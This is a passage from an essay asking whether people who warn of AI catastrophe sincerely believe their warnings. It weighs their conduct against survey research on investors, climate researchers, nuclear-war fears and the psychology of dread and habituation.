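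Manski's remedy is to ask people for their expectations as numerical probabilities. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked survey respondents how likely they are to lose their jobs, become victims of crime, die, or receive a given amount in Social Security benefits. Researchers can combine the answers with data on people's choices to check assumptions about expectations that they would otherwise have to make without evidence.

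Asking a person what he believes is a weak test of sincerity, because his stated credence is already in doubt and a liar can misstate his other beliefs too. But an observer can ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. He can ask the professor how likely he is to draw his pension, how likely his daughter is to finish university, how much a donation of £1,000 would reduce the danger, and what he would do differently if he put the risk at 10 per cent. If the professor says that everyone will almost certainly be dead in ten years and that he has a 70 per cent chance of drawing a pension in fifteen, his answers are inconsistent. Neither his values nor what he would have to give up to act can explain this, because both answers are only about what he expects. A practised liar could avoid such inconsistencies, but a person who only half-believes his prediction probably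 could not, and he may be as surprised by them as the observer.

It also helps to compare a person's conduct before and after he formed the belief. Someone who came to fear a catastrophe three years ago probably has much the same appetite for risk, love of his family and carelessness about paperwork as he did before, so a change in what he does is better evidence about his belief than any comparison with a stranger. The changes may be small, and a believer with a moderate credence should be making adjustments of about the same size as Kaufman's. He has become slightly more willing to put up with problems in his wrists and other joints rather than have treatment that would hurt now and help later, because medicine may soon be much better. He also suspects that buying solar panels was a mistake, since it tied up money he might want for something else.

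Mowshowitz observes that a person needs far less certainty to warn others loudly about AI, or to spend his working life on it, than to run up debts he could not repay if the world went on. At 10 per cent, a warning that takes an afternoon and might do some good easily passes the test $\Delta p \times V > C$ for anyone who cares about other people, while a reckless loan would probably ruin him. A person who warns everyone he meets and keeps his finances in order may therefore be acting just as someone with a credence of 10 per cent should.

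## How closely people act on dangers they are known to believe in

The model of retirement saving assumes that a worker has found the best response to the danger and acts on it, which hardly anyone does. Before an observer infers anything from a worried person's failure to do something, he should find the base rate, meaning how often people fail to do the same thing when nobody doubts that they believe in the danger. If nine out of ten such believers fail to do X, a person who warns of the danger and fails to do X is behaving like most of them, and his failure is poor evidence that he is pretending.

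The best people to study are those with no reason to pretend. An investor who tells a survey that share prices will fall gains nothing by lying, and a professor who has studied the climate for twenty years is unlikely to secretly doubt that it is warming.

### What attitudes predict

Psychologists have much more evidence on attitudes than on expectations. An attitude is how favourably a person regards something, such as nuclear power or giving blood. Kraus pooled 88 studies in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (1995) and found that attitudes substantially predict later behaviour. The link was closer for people who were certain of their attitude, had held it steadily, could recall it easily or had formed it through direct experience. Nobody has direct experience of human extinction, so we should expect attitudes to it to guide behaviour less than attitudes to things people have experienced.

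*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) pools 797 studies. For acts of average difficulty, under average social pressure, the mean correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If people are split into two equal groups by the strength of their attitude, and again by how much they do, about 63 per cent of those with stronger attitudes will be in the more active half, along with 37 per cent of those with weaker ones, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Anyone who used conduct to guess which half a person's attitude fell in would therefore be wrong more than a third of the time.

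The correlation was lower where people felt more social pressure or found the act harder. Critics of catastrophe warnings tend to ask for acts that are both difficult and socially awkward, such as emptying a pension, which a person would have to explain to their spouse. The correlation for such acts is presumably well below 0.41.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, traced many weak results to a mismatch between the attitude and the act. An attitude and an act each have a target, an action, a context and a time, and strong relations appeared only where at least the target and the action matched. Consistent with this, later work found that use of the contraceptive pill had a correlation of only 0.08 with general attitudes to contraception but 0.57 with a more specific attitude. The professor in Bloom's story made a claim about AI that mentioned no action, so the claim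 is a poor match for his pension contributions. To find out whether he acts on what he thinks about pensions, an observer should ask what he thinks of paying into one this year.

According to an older review, *Attitudes and behavior*, the usual results are strong enough to show that attitudes matter, but too weak for attitudes to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures". The results are also too weak to justify the argument from conduct, which uses behaviour as a substitute for knowing what someone thinks.

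An attitude also differs from an expectation. A woman can hate the idea of nuclear war and be confident that it will never happen. Research in which people estimate probabilities is closer to the case of someone warning about a catastrophe, and the best of this research is about money.

### Investors and their own forecasts

Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, surveyed clients of Vanguard, one of the world's largest investment managers, every two months from February 2017 to June 2020. They collected 46,419 responses and matched them to the clients' holdings and trades, so they did not have to rely on clients' own reports of what they had done. The average respondent was 60 years old and had $520,000 with the firm.

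Economists have a standard formula for the share of his money that an investor should hold in equities, meaning company shares:

$$\text{equity share} = \frac{E[R] - R_f}{\gamma \sigma^2}.$$

Here $E[R]$ is the return the investor expects from shares, $R_f$ is the return on a safe asset and $\gamma$ is his relative risk aversion. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much share returns vary from year to year, and has historically been about 20 per cent. With a risk aversion of 4, $\gamma\sigma^2$ is 0.16, so each extra percentage point of expected return should add about 6 points to his equity share. Giglio and colleagues found that it added 0.7 points. An investor who expected 10 per cent rather than 5 held three or four points more in shares, while the formula implies about 31 points more.

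Extreme caution can't explain this. The investors would need a risk aversion of 36 to fit the formula, while values measured in experiments are usually between 3 and 10. Anyone that cautious would also own hardly any shares, but these investors had two-thirds of their money in shares.

Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the answers. The survey asked for the expected return both as a single figure and as probabilities for different ranges, and the two answers had a correlation of only 0.49. After correcting for this, Giglio and colleagues put the response at about 1.2 points, still only a fifth of the formula's figure. Respondents gave these loosely related answers within ten minutes and had no reason to mislead anyone, so a festival speaker's 99% may also be only a rough guide to what he expects, even when he is trying to be honest.

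Inertia explains much of the rest. Investors who turned over at least 4 per cent of their portfolio each month responded more than twice as strongly as those who turned over less than 0.5 per cent. Investors who frequently logged in or were extremely confident in their forecasts also responded more strongly. For the minority of investors with all three traits, the response was about 3.6 points, not far from what the formula requires, although that estimate is imprecise.

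The researchers found that a change in an investor's beliefs barely predicted when he would trade, but when he did trade, it helped predict whether he bought or sold shares, and how many. So if someone who has recently come to fear a catastrophe has left an old pension arrangement alone for three years, he may simply not have looked at it. Among Vanguard clients whose employers enrolled them automatically, 89 per cent still had everything in the default fund a year later. An observer would learn more from what the person chose the last time he had to fill in a pension form anyway, for instance when he started a new job.

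Survey respondents also estimated the chance that shares would lose more than 30 per cent of their value within a year, and their average answer was 5.3 per cent. Among investors who expected the same average return, those who put this chance 10 percentage points higher held only about 1 percentage point less in shares. When the pandemic brought American share prices down by a third in early 2020, the average return that respondents expected over the next year fell from over 6 per cent to just over 2 per cent, yet they made only modest cuts to their shareholdings.

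Vanguard's clients acted only weakly on their stated expectations for the stock market, but few people would conclude that they were lying about those expectations. Only 2.5 to 4 per cent of clients answered the survey when first invited, and respondents logged in about twice as often as clients who ignored it. Since the respondents were fairly attentive, the average client may act on his expectations even less.

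### Climate researchers who fly

Climate researchers are often accused of not believing their own warnings, because they tell other people to cut their emissions and then fly to conferences. Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues surveyed 1,408 researchers in more than fifty countries for *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (2020). They compared 219 people for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of their work with about 830 who did not work on it at all. The climate researchers typically took about five work flights a year, and the others took about four.

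Fieldwork explained only part of why climate scientists flew more than other researchers. Seniority made a considerable difference to how much researchers flew, but their level of worry about climate change had no detectable effect. Lorraine Whitmarsh says in Cardiff University's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests* that climate change professors, who know the most, "fly more than any other group".

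In the survey, climate researchers flew more than historians and musicologists, so their flights alone would suggest that they care less about the climate. The survey also asked what people had done specifically to reduce their emissions, which is a fairer test of their concern.

| Act | Climate researchers | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Offset work flights at least occasionally | 43.8% | 25.8% |
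| Chose another means of transport for work in the past year because of its carbon footprint | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| Stayed away from a work event in the past year because of the carbon footprint | 29.2% | 5% |

The climate researchers were nearly six times as likely to have stayed away from an event because of the trip's carbon emissions. How often someone flies depends on his job, his budget and the distance to the nearest conference as well as his beliefs. Turning down a trip because of its emissions is much more closely connected to the belief. But this second test relied on respondents to report their own motives, and a researcher who wanted to look consistent could have exaggerated.

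Even by their own account, 71 per cent of the climate researchers had not skipped any event for this reason in the past year. So if a critic finds that a particular climate researcher hasn't turned down a trip lately, the researcher is behaving like most of her colleagues. The true share may be even higher, since only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and people who feel strongly about flying were probably more likely to respond.

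In a second study, Whitmarsh and colleagues gave 362 researchers a text to read, and those who read about the effects of aviation became more willing to fly less and to support restrictions at work. Researchers' willingness to fly less followed their attitudes and sense of obligation, but how much they actually flew depended more on circumstances such as where they lived.

Hall, Lewis and Ellsworth (2018) followed 600 American adults for a year and grouped them by their beliefs about climate change as sceptical, cautiously worried or highly concerned. According to Pacific Standard's *On Climate Change, a Disconnect Between Attitudes and Behavior*, the sceptics opposed climate policies but were the most likely to report green behaviour, such as recycling, taking public transport and carrying reusable shopping bags. The highly concerned reported less of this behaviour but were the strongest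 supporters of government action.

The sceptics' conduct does not show that they were secretly the most worried. Some people carry reusable bags because shops charge for disposable ones, and some take the bus because they have no car. The highly concerned may have supported laws because they thought a law does more for the climate than one household's recycling. But supporting a law in a survey requires no sacrifice, so their answers are only weak evidence of how much they would do.

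Kim, Eom and colleagues (2024) note that people's climate beliefs tend to match their support for climate action more closely when they have higher social and economic status. Someone with little money who does nothing about climate change may therefore believe in the danger as firmly as a rich neighbour with solar panels.

### Floods, earthquakes and fatal illness

People also respond weakly to dangers that could kill them. Most theories assume that people who see a high risk will prepare for it, but researchers studying floods, droughts, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, wildfires and landslides have repeatedly found people who see the risk clearly and have prepared nothing. They call this the risk perception paradox. They have also found that how people perceive a hazard depends mainly on whether they have lived through one and whether they trust the authorities, and less on age, income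 or education.

The paradox is less puzzling when considered from one householder's point of view. A man on a flood plain may know the river will flood one day and like living beside it enough to accept that. He may think flood defences are the council's job, or he may rent his flat and have no right to alter it. He can believe the flood is coming in all of these cases. A person who fears AI, thinks governments ought to deal with it and sees nothing useful he could do himself is in much the same position.

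People with a fatal diagnosis most resemble Bloom's professor, because they think they will very probably die soon and usually have no motive to exaggerate that belief. They spend more on medical care, but otherwise they seem to handle money much as before, with only moderate changes in what they give away, invest and spend.

This comparison is too favorable to the professor. A dying man has reason to keep his savings even if he is certain to die within the year, because he can leave them to his children. The professor expects his children to die when he does, so he couldn't give that reason for keeping his own savings.

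### Savers who feared nuclear war

Research on the fear of nuclear war found that people's conduct changed substantially with their beliefs. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, argued that a greater threat shortens the time people expect to live, which makes them less willing to put off spending. He added measures of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for the American saving rate after the Second World War. One measure was the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe.

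An earlier version of the work, Slemrod's *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), reported a large and statistically significant effect in every test, but he did not consider the results conclusive. His caution was sensible, because a country has only one saving rate a year and many other things that affect saving changed during the same decades as the clock.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984, using Gallup surveys of the share of people in each who thought a world war likely. The net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where that share was 10 points higher.

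A fall of 4.1 points in the national saving rate is far too large if only the frightened people changed their saving. Suppose everyone earns the same and one person in ten becomes convinced that war is likely. Each of these people would have to cut his saving by 41 per cent of his income, and very few people save that much in the first place. In the saving model, a logarithmic saver, who starts out saving half his income, makes a cut of that size when his credence rises from zero to 90 per cent.

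Two explanations are more likely. The Gallup answers may have reflected a milder fear across the whole population, which led many people to each save a little less. Or the countries that feared war most may have saved less for unrelated reasons, which is hard to rule out with only twenty countries.

In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod studied individuals through telephone surveys from April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who professed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, and their saving plans were more modest relative to what they already saved. The relationship held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

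This is better evidence, but a comparison between people can't show that the fear came first. Someone who is short of money and gloomy by nature may both save little and expect the worst, and a telephone survey can only partly control for those differences. The respondents also described their own finances, whereas Giglio and colleagues could look at the accounts. The nuclear studies make it plausible that fear of a catastrophe reduces saving, but the Vanguard data are a more reliable guide to the size of the effect, and they suggest it is small.

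Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military. He recalled that colleagues there did not pay into their pensions because they did not expect to live long enough to draw them. If he was right, their behavior roughly fits the saving model for people with a very high credence in catastrophe. But this is one man's recollection, and estimating a base rate would also require knowing how many equally frightened colleagues kept paying in.

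### Ranking acts by difficulty

Among people who worry about the climate, many recycle but few give up flying. This is usually described as a gap between attitude and behaviour. The psychologist Florian Kaiser and his colleagues, who developed an idea of Donald Campbell's from the 1960s, propose using it to measure how strong people's attitudes are. In their view, some acts are harder than others, and a person who does the harder ones shows a stronger attitude.

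They begin with a list of acts that serve the same goal and rank them by difficulty, which they judge from how few people do each one. The probability $P$ that a particular person does a particular act then depends on the strength of his attitude, $\theta$, and the difficulty of the act, $\delta$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \delta.$$

If the two are equal, he has a 50 per cent chance of doing it. The chance falls to 12 per cent if the act is two units harder and rises to 88 per cent if it is two units easier.

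Telling an interviewer that climate change is serious is also an act, and one of the easiest. A man who says so, recycles, and still flies to Spain every summer is therefore consistent on this account. His attitude is moderate, and he has gone about as far up the ranking as people with moderate attitudes go. It would be much stranger if he had given up flying but wouldn't make the effort to sign a petition against a new runway.

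Figures from Whitmarsh and colleagues, though collected for another purpose, illustrate such a ranking. Offsetting flights was the most common of the three acts, followed by using other transport and then by not making the trip. The order was the same for climate researchers and for everyone else. The method depends on this shared order, because a single ranking is meaningless if each group finds different acts hard.

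The model also implies that the odds of doing each act should differ between the two groups by roughly the same factor. It fits only loosely, since the climate researchers' odds were about two times as high for offsetting, three times for using other transport and eight times for staying away. The groups differed most on the hardest act. Staying away from a conference because of its carbon footprint would therefore be good evidence that a researcher was worried about the climate, but we could infer little if she hadn't done so, since most climate researchers hadn't either.

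The actions of people who warn about AI could be ranked by how much commitment they show, from signing an open letter, to giving away a tenth of one's income, to abandoning a successful career. Yoshua Bengio, who left mainstream AI research to work on safety, would rank near the top. A critic who points out that someone else has done less than Bengio shows that this person is less committed, but the person may still sincerely believe their own warnings.

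Pension contributions don't belong in this ranking, because stopping them does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The ranking also requires each act to be roughly as difficult for one person as for another, and often it isn't. An engineer with ten job offers can resign from an AI company far more easily than a colleague whose visa depends on staying.

Kaiser's $\theta$, like the conduct it is calculated from, reflects a person's values and how effective he thinks action would be, as well as what he expects, so it is also not a credence. And because the method defines an attitude by what people do, the attitude cannot then explain why they do it. The method is still better than picking one conspicuous act and treating it as a test that a believer must pass.

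### People who expect an AI catastrophe

As of October 2026, there appears to be no sound survey of how people who expect an AI catastrophe save, plan their families or choose their careers. The evidence consists of people's own accounts, such as Kaufman's and the forum threads about pensions. These people chose to post, and those who have changed nothing may see little reason to. The accounts therefore show that some believers cut their saving, but not what share do.

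A good survey could follow the Vanguard one. Researchers would ask people several times, in different words, how likely they are to die in a catastrophe before retirement, and link the answers to their pension accounts from before and after they formed the belief. They would need a large sample, because the effect is probably small. Suppose people respond to this risk a fifth as strongly as they should under the saving model, which is roughly how strongly Vanguard's clients responded to their own forecasts, corrected for noise. A saver with logarithmic utility and a credence of 20 per cent, who should cut his saving from £9,000 a year to £8,000, would then cut it to £8,800. With a risk aversion of 3, he would cut it by about £70.

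On the same assumption, Bloom's professor would cut his saving by between an eighth and a fifth, although his 99 per cent forecast ought to make him cut it by at least two-thirds. The assumption is a guess carried over from share trading, and people may respond more fully to a belief as extreme as his. But if he did cut his saving by an eighth, he would be acting on his forecast about as closely as investors act on theirs.

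## When temperament explains the gap

Many of Vanguard's clients believed their own forecasts but hardly acted on them, partly because they seldom looked at their accounts. Similar traits can keep a far more frightening belief from showing in someone's conduct. An engineer might spend a month reading about AI and conclude that there is a 40 per cent chance of it killing everyone within twenty years. She tells nobody, so she isn't trying to impress anyone. A year later, her friends have noticed no change in her. She may never have felt afraid, or the fear may have worn off before she acted on it.

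### Why a high probability may not frighten anyone

Most theories of choice assume that the engineer weighs how likely and how bad each outcome would be, and acts on the result. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that this leaves out what she feels while deciding. The older theories can include emotions she expects to have later, such as regret, as further consequences to weigh. But the dread she feels now also depends on things those theories leave out, such as how vividly she pictures the outcome, how soon it might come and what mood she was already in. Her dread responds to probability too, but differently from her judgement. When the feeling and the judgement conflict, she often acts on the feeling.

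People with anxiety disorders usually know that the situations they dread are nearly harmless. Many people without a disorder fear plane crashes, which they consider highly unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely. An observer who inferred beliefs from fear would misjudge both groups. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite work by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and others on patients whose brain abnormalities block the bodily reactions that normally accompany a risky choice. These patients reason almost normally but handle risk much worse than other people. A healthy person who feels nothing at the thought of extinction may be a little like them, but only in response to that danger.

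Elke Weber (2006) applied the same idea to climate change. She explains that the system that produces fear learns from experience, just as someone who has been sick after a meal comes to dislike the food. Nobody can learn to fear human extinction this way.

In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes being convinced by the arguments about AI risk while his gut still expected life to go on as normal. When he first heard about the risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the arguments strong and went to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, but he still couldn't picture what the arguments described. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities and a pandemic made him think of body bags, but for AI he could only come up with nanobots, which he wasn't good at imagining. When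 he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, the colleague suggested "whirling knives". Some of the people he met in the field were depressed or badly frightened, but lots of them reacted as he did.

He used to treat this as a reason to doubt the arguments, since gut feelings can reflect things that a person's reasoning misses. He now gives it less weight, because gut feelings are plainly wrong in some cases. Young men who would have agreed that trenches are horrible still set off for war without feeling that horror. Everyone knows that he will die, yet a patient may be shocked when a doctor gives him months to live. We don't take the patient's earlier calm as evidence that he thought he would live forever.

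The comparison with death is a better excuse for the engineer than for Bloom's professor. Most healthy people expect to die decades from now, and people are usually calm about things that far away. The professor thought everyone had about ten years left, which is more like a terminal diagnosis, and people do react to those, at least at first.

A higher death toll does not add much to the fear either. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), by Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters, describes feeling and analysis as two separate ways of responding to danger. Slovic, a psychologist, has long studied what he calls psychic numbing. In experiments published in 1997, he and three colleagues found that people saw less benefit in saving a fixed number of lives when more lives were at risk overall. If the feeling grows more slowly than the number of deaths, eight billion deaths will seem far less than a million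 times as bad as eight thousand. In a 2006 essay quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky went further and suggested that extinction sets off a different way of thinking. He had noticed that people who would be horrified to learn their child had cancer could discuss the end of humanity calmly.

### Getting used to it

The engineer may have been frightened at first. *If Anyone Builds It* describes AI researchers comparing their estimates of the probability of doom around the water cooler, and quotes a former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence who put his at "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent". Giving such an estimate for the first time might keep someone awake, but it becomes small talk with enough repetition.

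People can be calm about a danger and still care about it. Anaesthetists had grown used to their patients' deaths, but in the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and far fewer patients died.

People get used to the events as well as to the numbers. Carlsmith had once expected to be alarmed when AI systems could do things like pass a two-hour coding interview in four minutes. When they began to do such things, he was still wearing the same socks and still had back pain, which made it easy to think that this couldn't be the frightening thing he had had in mind.

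A commenter named Robert, on a 2021 blog post about the subject, proposed that each person has a nearly fixed level of anxiety. Bad news, even a death sentence, raises it for a few weeks or months, and then it sinks back. He gave himself as an example. He has young children and thinks it very probable that AI will end their lives. For a while he harangued everyone he knew, and they put up with it and ignored him. Now he says he is "relaxing into hedonistic fatalism". Robert is an amateur and may have the timing wrong. But if fear fades at anything like that rate, an observer can learn more from someone's behavior in the month after he was convinced than from his behavior three years later.

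### Daring, weakness and embarrassment

Some people are drawn to danger. Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a rocket car, a rocket train and a rocket plane by 1929, died the next year when one of his experimental engines exploded. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", but had then decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He said he would like to be alive to see the outcome even if it was going to be bad for humanity. Someone who says this may fully believe in the danger. A taste for danger explains why someone would risk his own life, as Valier mainly did. To explain why he would also risk everyone else's, we have to add that he cares less about other people than most do, or that he has some reason to think taking the risk will help them.

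A person may also have a weak will, meaning that she judges an act to be best, is free to do it, and does something else. Suppose the engineer has decided to give a tenth of her salary to safety research. Setting up the payment would take a dull evening and leave her with less money from this month on. Waiting a month makes almost no difference to anyone's safety, so she puts it off, and next month the same reasoning applies. People who know they do this often find ways to prevent it. The economist Thomas Schelling documented the sophisticated tactics that people use to overcome their own emotions, and a standing order set up in a moment of resolve would be a modest example. If the engineer has done something like this, it is good evidence that she means what she says, because someone who was only pretending would have no reason to guard against her own delay.

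Other people's expectations can keep a person from acting on a sincere belief, even if her will is strong. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley sat students in a waiting room and let smoke in through a vent. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it. The students could see the smoke, and it can only be harder to speak up about a danger that nobody can see. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015 anyone who talked seriously about AI destroying the world got the kind of puzzled look "that many humans fear worse than death". Robert stopped talking about it at home because his wife thought his attitude was depressing and it made her angry.

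A conventional life is also easier to plan and justify than an unusual one. A young couple can ask any relative how to buy a house, save and choose a school, and nobody will ask them why they are doing it. There is no accepted way to live with a 40 per cent chance of extinction. People who believe in that risk have to work out any departure from the usual plan themselves and then explain it to friends and family, so it is not surprising that they often go on living like their neighbours.

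### The missing mood

In *The Missing Moods* (2016), Bryan Caplan compares how a reasonable person who held a given view would feel with how its supporters actually feel. Modern war almost always kills many innocent people, so a reasonable hawk would be full of sorrow and keep looking for a peaceful way out. The hawks Caplan has come across are angry and macho, and some of them laugh when he brings up civilian deaths. He therefore gives little weight to what they say about war.

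Caplan doesn't doubt that the hawks want war. He treats a missing mood as a reason to distrust someone's judgement, and he considers a calm speaker more reliable than a hysterical one. He also finds missing moods among his allies, such as pacifists who sympathise with the evil regimes they refuse to fight.

Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the idea to question whether people believed what they said about AI. He and his colleagues had talked to many machine learning researchers who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation within a few decades at 5, 15 or even 40 per cent. Often these researchers didn't seem upset, and didn't seem to be doing anything about it. *Musk's non-missing mood* (Muehlhauser, 2021) contrasted them with Elon Musk. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about AI, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath and said he had tried for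 years to get people to slow down and nobody had listened. Muehlhauser thought Musk felt the danger viscerally, and noted that he was spending a good deal of his time and money on it.

Four years later Musk's company, xAI, presented Grok 4 in a livestream, where a colleague said that even Grok 2 had been only a concept a year earlier. Fortune (2025) described Musk's zeal to catch up with his nemesis and then eclipse him. He may have been sincere both with Rogan and in 2025, if he had come to think that racing was the best option left. But anyone who took his sadness as a sign that he would hold back would have been wrong. Musk is only one man, and a very unusual one, but Muehlhauser chose him as an example of the right mood.

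If Anyone Builds It explains the calm of two executives differently. It attributes Dario Amodei's smile, as he gave his odds of a catastrophe, to his having grown used to the risk. Sam Altman joked about the great companies that would come before the end, and the book suggests that people who talk like this have heard some arguments, would feel stupid dismissing them in front of their friends, and joke to show how unworried they are. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from either man's mood which of them had grown used to the risk, or whether Amodei's belief is any deeper than Altman's.

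Yudkowsky's own composure is a difficulty for the argument. He expects the world to end unless people change course, and in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025) he complains about journalists who ask how he is coping because they want to write about his tortured soul. He tells them he greatly dislikes drama, and says he decided not to be the clichéd character they were hoping for. So his composure is at least partly a choice, and he maintains it while holding about as high a credence in catastrophe as anyone. He could fairly reply that the complaint on his site is also that Altman lacks any "desperate drive to do something about it", whereas he has worked on the problem for more than two decades. That is a good reply, but it relies on what the two men have done rather than on their moods.

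Readers of Econlib, the site where Caplan first published the essay, raised other objections. One pointed out that Caplan's own posts in favour of open borders are rarely anguished, although he thinks billions of people are poor because they can't move. Another said that public figures choose their moods for effect, so the moods they show are often uninformative. A third thought the argument could be used against anyone, since it implies that an anti-communist, for instance, ought to mourn the loss of perfect equality. This last objection is strong when the two sides disagree about the harms, because the hawk may not think the war will kill many innocent people. It is weaker when the argument is applied to a researcher who says there is a 40 per cent chance of everyone dying, since he has stated the harm himself.

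He might still ask why he should be distressed. One of Muehlhauser's readers observed that a person's chance of getting cancer in the next few decades is about as high as many estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, or higher, and people who know this don't spend their days grieving. The comparison isn't exact, because cancer wouldn't kill his whole family too, but it suggests that a sincere believer would be calm most of the time.

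How strongly a person's calm suggests that he is pretending depends on how many sincere believers are calm in the same circumstances. Nobody has measured this, so these numbers are invented. Suppose that three years after they say they were convinced, 90 out of 100 sincere believers seem calm on an ordinary day, and so do 98 out of 100 pretenders. An observer who starts out thinking that sincerity and pretence are equally likely, and sees that the person is calm, should raise the probability of pretence from 50 to 52 per cent. Now suppose that he instead sees the person on the evening when the person says the arguments first persuaded him, and that only 40 out of 100 sincere believers are calm then, compared with the same 98 out of 100 pretenders. The probability of pretence then rises from 50 to 71 per cent.

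A person's lack of distress is some evidence that he doesn't sincerely believe a catastrophe is coming, if the professed belief is new and he is talking privately about people he loves. The evidence is stronger if smaller dangers easily upset him. If a father can't sleep before his daughter's routine operation but cheerfully says that she will be dead before she is ten, it is hard to believe he means it. A professor's jokes to a festival audience don't justify the same doubt, because anyone on a stage is trying to entertain.

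### What temperament predicts

Temperament is lasting, so it should show in other parts of a person's life. If the engineer underreacts to danger in general, she has probably also put off the heart test her doctor advised two years ago, even though she believes the doctor. If she goes to every screening on time, checks her smoke alarm every month and insures her phone, temperament is a poor explanation of why AI is the only danger she ignores. A neglected heart test on its own proves little, since many people with no views on extinction also put off medical tests.

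By this test, temperament does not fully explain Robert's calm, despite his own theory about anxiety. He says he began preparing for lockdown within a week of the first reports from Wuhan in early 2020, and pressed everyone he knew to support quarantine. Someone who does that is not generally passive in the face of danger. He also says he can do nothing about AI because he has neither the money nor the personality to influence large numbers of people. His inaction has more to do with this belief that he can't make a difference, and perhaps with avoiding conflict at home.

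Someone held back by temperament should also do more when the act becomes easy. If the engineer's employer offered to send part of her salary to safety research and she only had to tick a box, we should expect her to be much more likely to tick it than a colleague who thinks the danger is nonsense. The offer should be private, because a pretender would tick the box if other people were watching. If she keeps turning down easy, private acts that she says would help, weakness of will and fear of embarrassment no longer explain much.

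She should respond to vividness too. Carlsmith had expected AI to improve quickly and had no particular reason to be surprised by the systems that appeared in 2022 and 2023, but using them still made him more worried. He also had a nightmare in which a new AI wrote each member of an audience a message that no familiar intelligence could have written, and he thought, "it's just like they said". When he woke, he noticed that "they" were people who worried about AI, including himself.

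People whose temperament keeps them from acting on their beliefs usually have no strong reason to hide it. Carlsmith wrote a long essay about the gap between his head and his gut, and he advises anyone who professes a belief without feeling it or acting on it to "stop and wonder". Robert described his own gap to strangers. Bloom's professor avoided the subject, which fits this explanation less well, although he may only have been embarrassed. A pretender who has been caught out can also say that he is bad at acting on his beliefs, so an admission is more convincing when the person makes it before anyone has accused him and can say what he should have done and when he meant to do it.

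Numbness, habituation and weakness of will explain what people fail to do much better than what they work hard at. They can explain why someone neglects a pension for years, but not why someone founds an AI company, which takes years of effort and many decisions that the founder could have made differently. An appetite for risk might explain that, but then the founder should take risks in other parts of life as well.

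### When the explanation fits everything

A determined defender can use temperament to explain any conduct, saying that a calm engineer has got used to the danger or that a weeping one finds it vivid. Slovic's research found that people are most troubled by hazards that they can't control, that could kill very many people, and that are new, invisible or slow to do harm. Extinction by AI has all of these features, so the engineer should be terrified according to Slovic's research, but according to Weber's account she should feel very little, because she has no experience of anything like it. Citing whichever finding fits her conduct therefore doesn't explain it.

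Again, an observer can avoid this by making the prediction first. They can find out how she handles her health and money, predict which easy steps someone like her would take if she believed in the danger, and then accept what her conduct shows.

Even when temperament does fit, it can be hard to distinguish from half-belief. Carlsmith shows why with an example. Suppose the engineer is 80 per cent sure that the next generation of AI will be frighteningly clever. Thinking about it from a distance, she puts the chance of doom at 20 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't, which makes 18 per cent overall. Then the new system arrives, it is as clever as she expected, and with the thing in front of her she says 50 per cent. If she had known that she would react like this, and trusted the reaction, she should have said

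$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

from the start. Her gut had kept her calm, and it had also kept her number down.

Consistency limits how likely a person can think it is that her credence will rise by a given factor. Her credence today, $p$, should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. If she has a probability $q$ of reaching $x$ times her present credence, that possibility alone contributes $q \times xp$ to the average. This can't exceed $p$, so $q$ can be at most $1/x$. Going from 18 to 50 per cent multiplies her credence by about 2.8, so she should have thought the rise at most 36 per cent likely, but she was 80 per cent sure she would see what caused it.

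An observer should therefore ask for her estimate again once the danger has become vivid. If she starts to act and her estimate stays the same, she held the belief all along and temperament had kept her from acting on it. If her estimate jumps when she has learned nothing new, she had not fully believed the old one. A small rise can be justified, however. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is on a river that has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a waterfall, and the waterfall would have a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. Their chance of dying starts at 8 per cent and justifiably rises to 10 per cent once they pass the place where they would have seen a sign if there were no waterfall.

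Gut feelings about a danger are sometimes wrong when the danger is close. A man who is terrified of flying will raise his estimate of the chance of a crash as soon as he boards, and he would do better to keep the estimate he made at home. But Carlsmith generally trusts his later views about AI, because he will have seen more by then.

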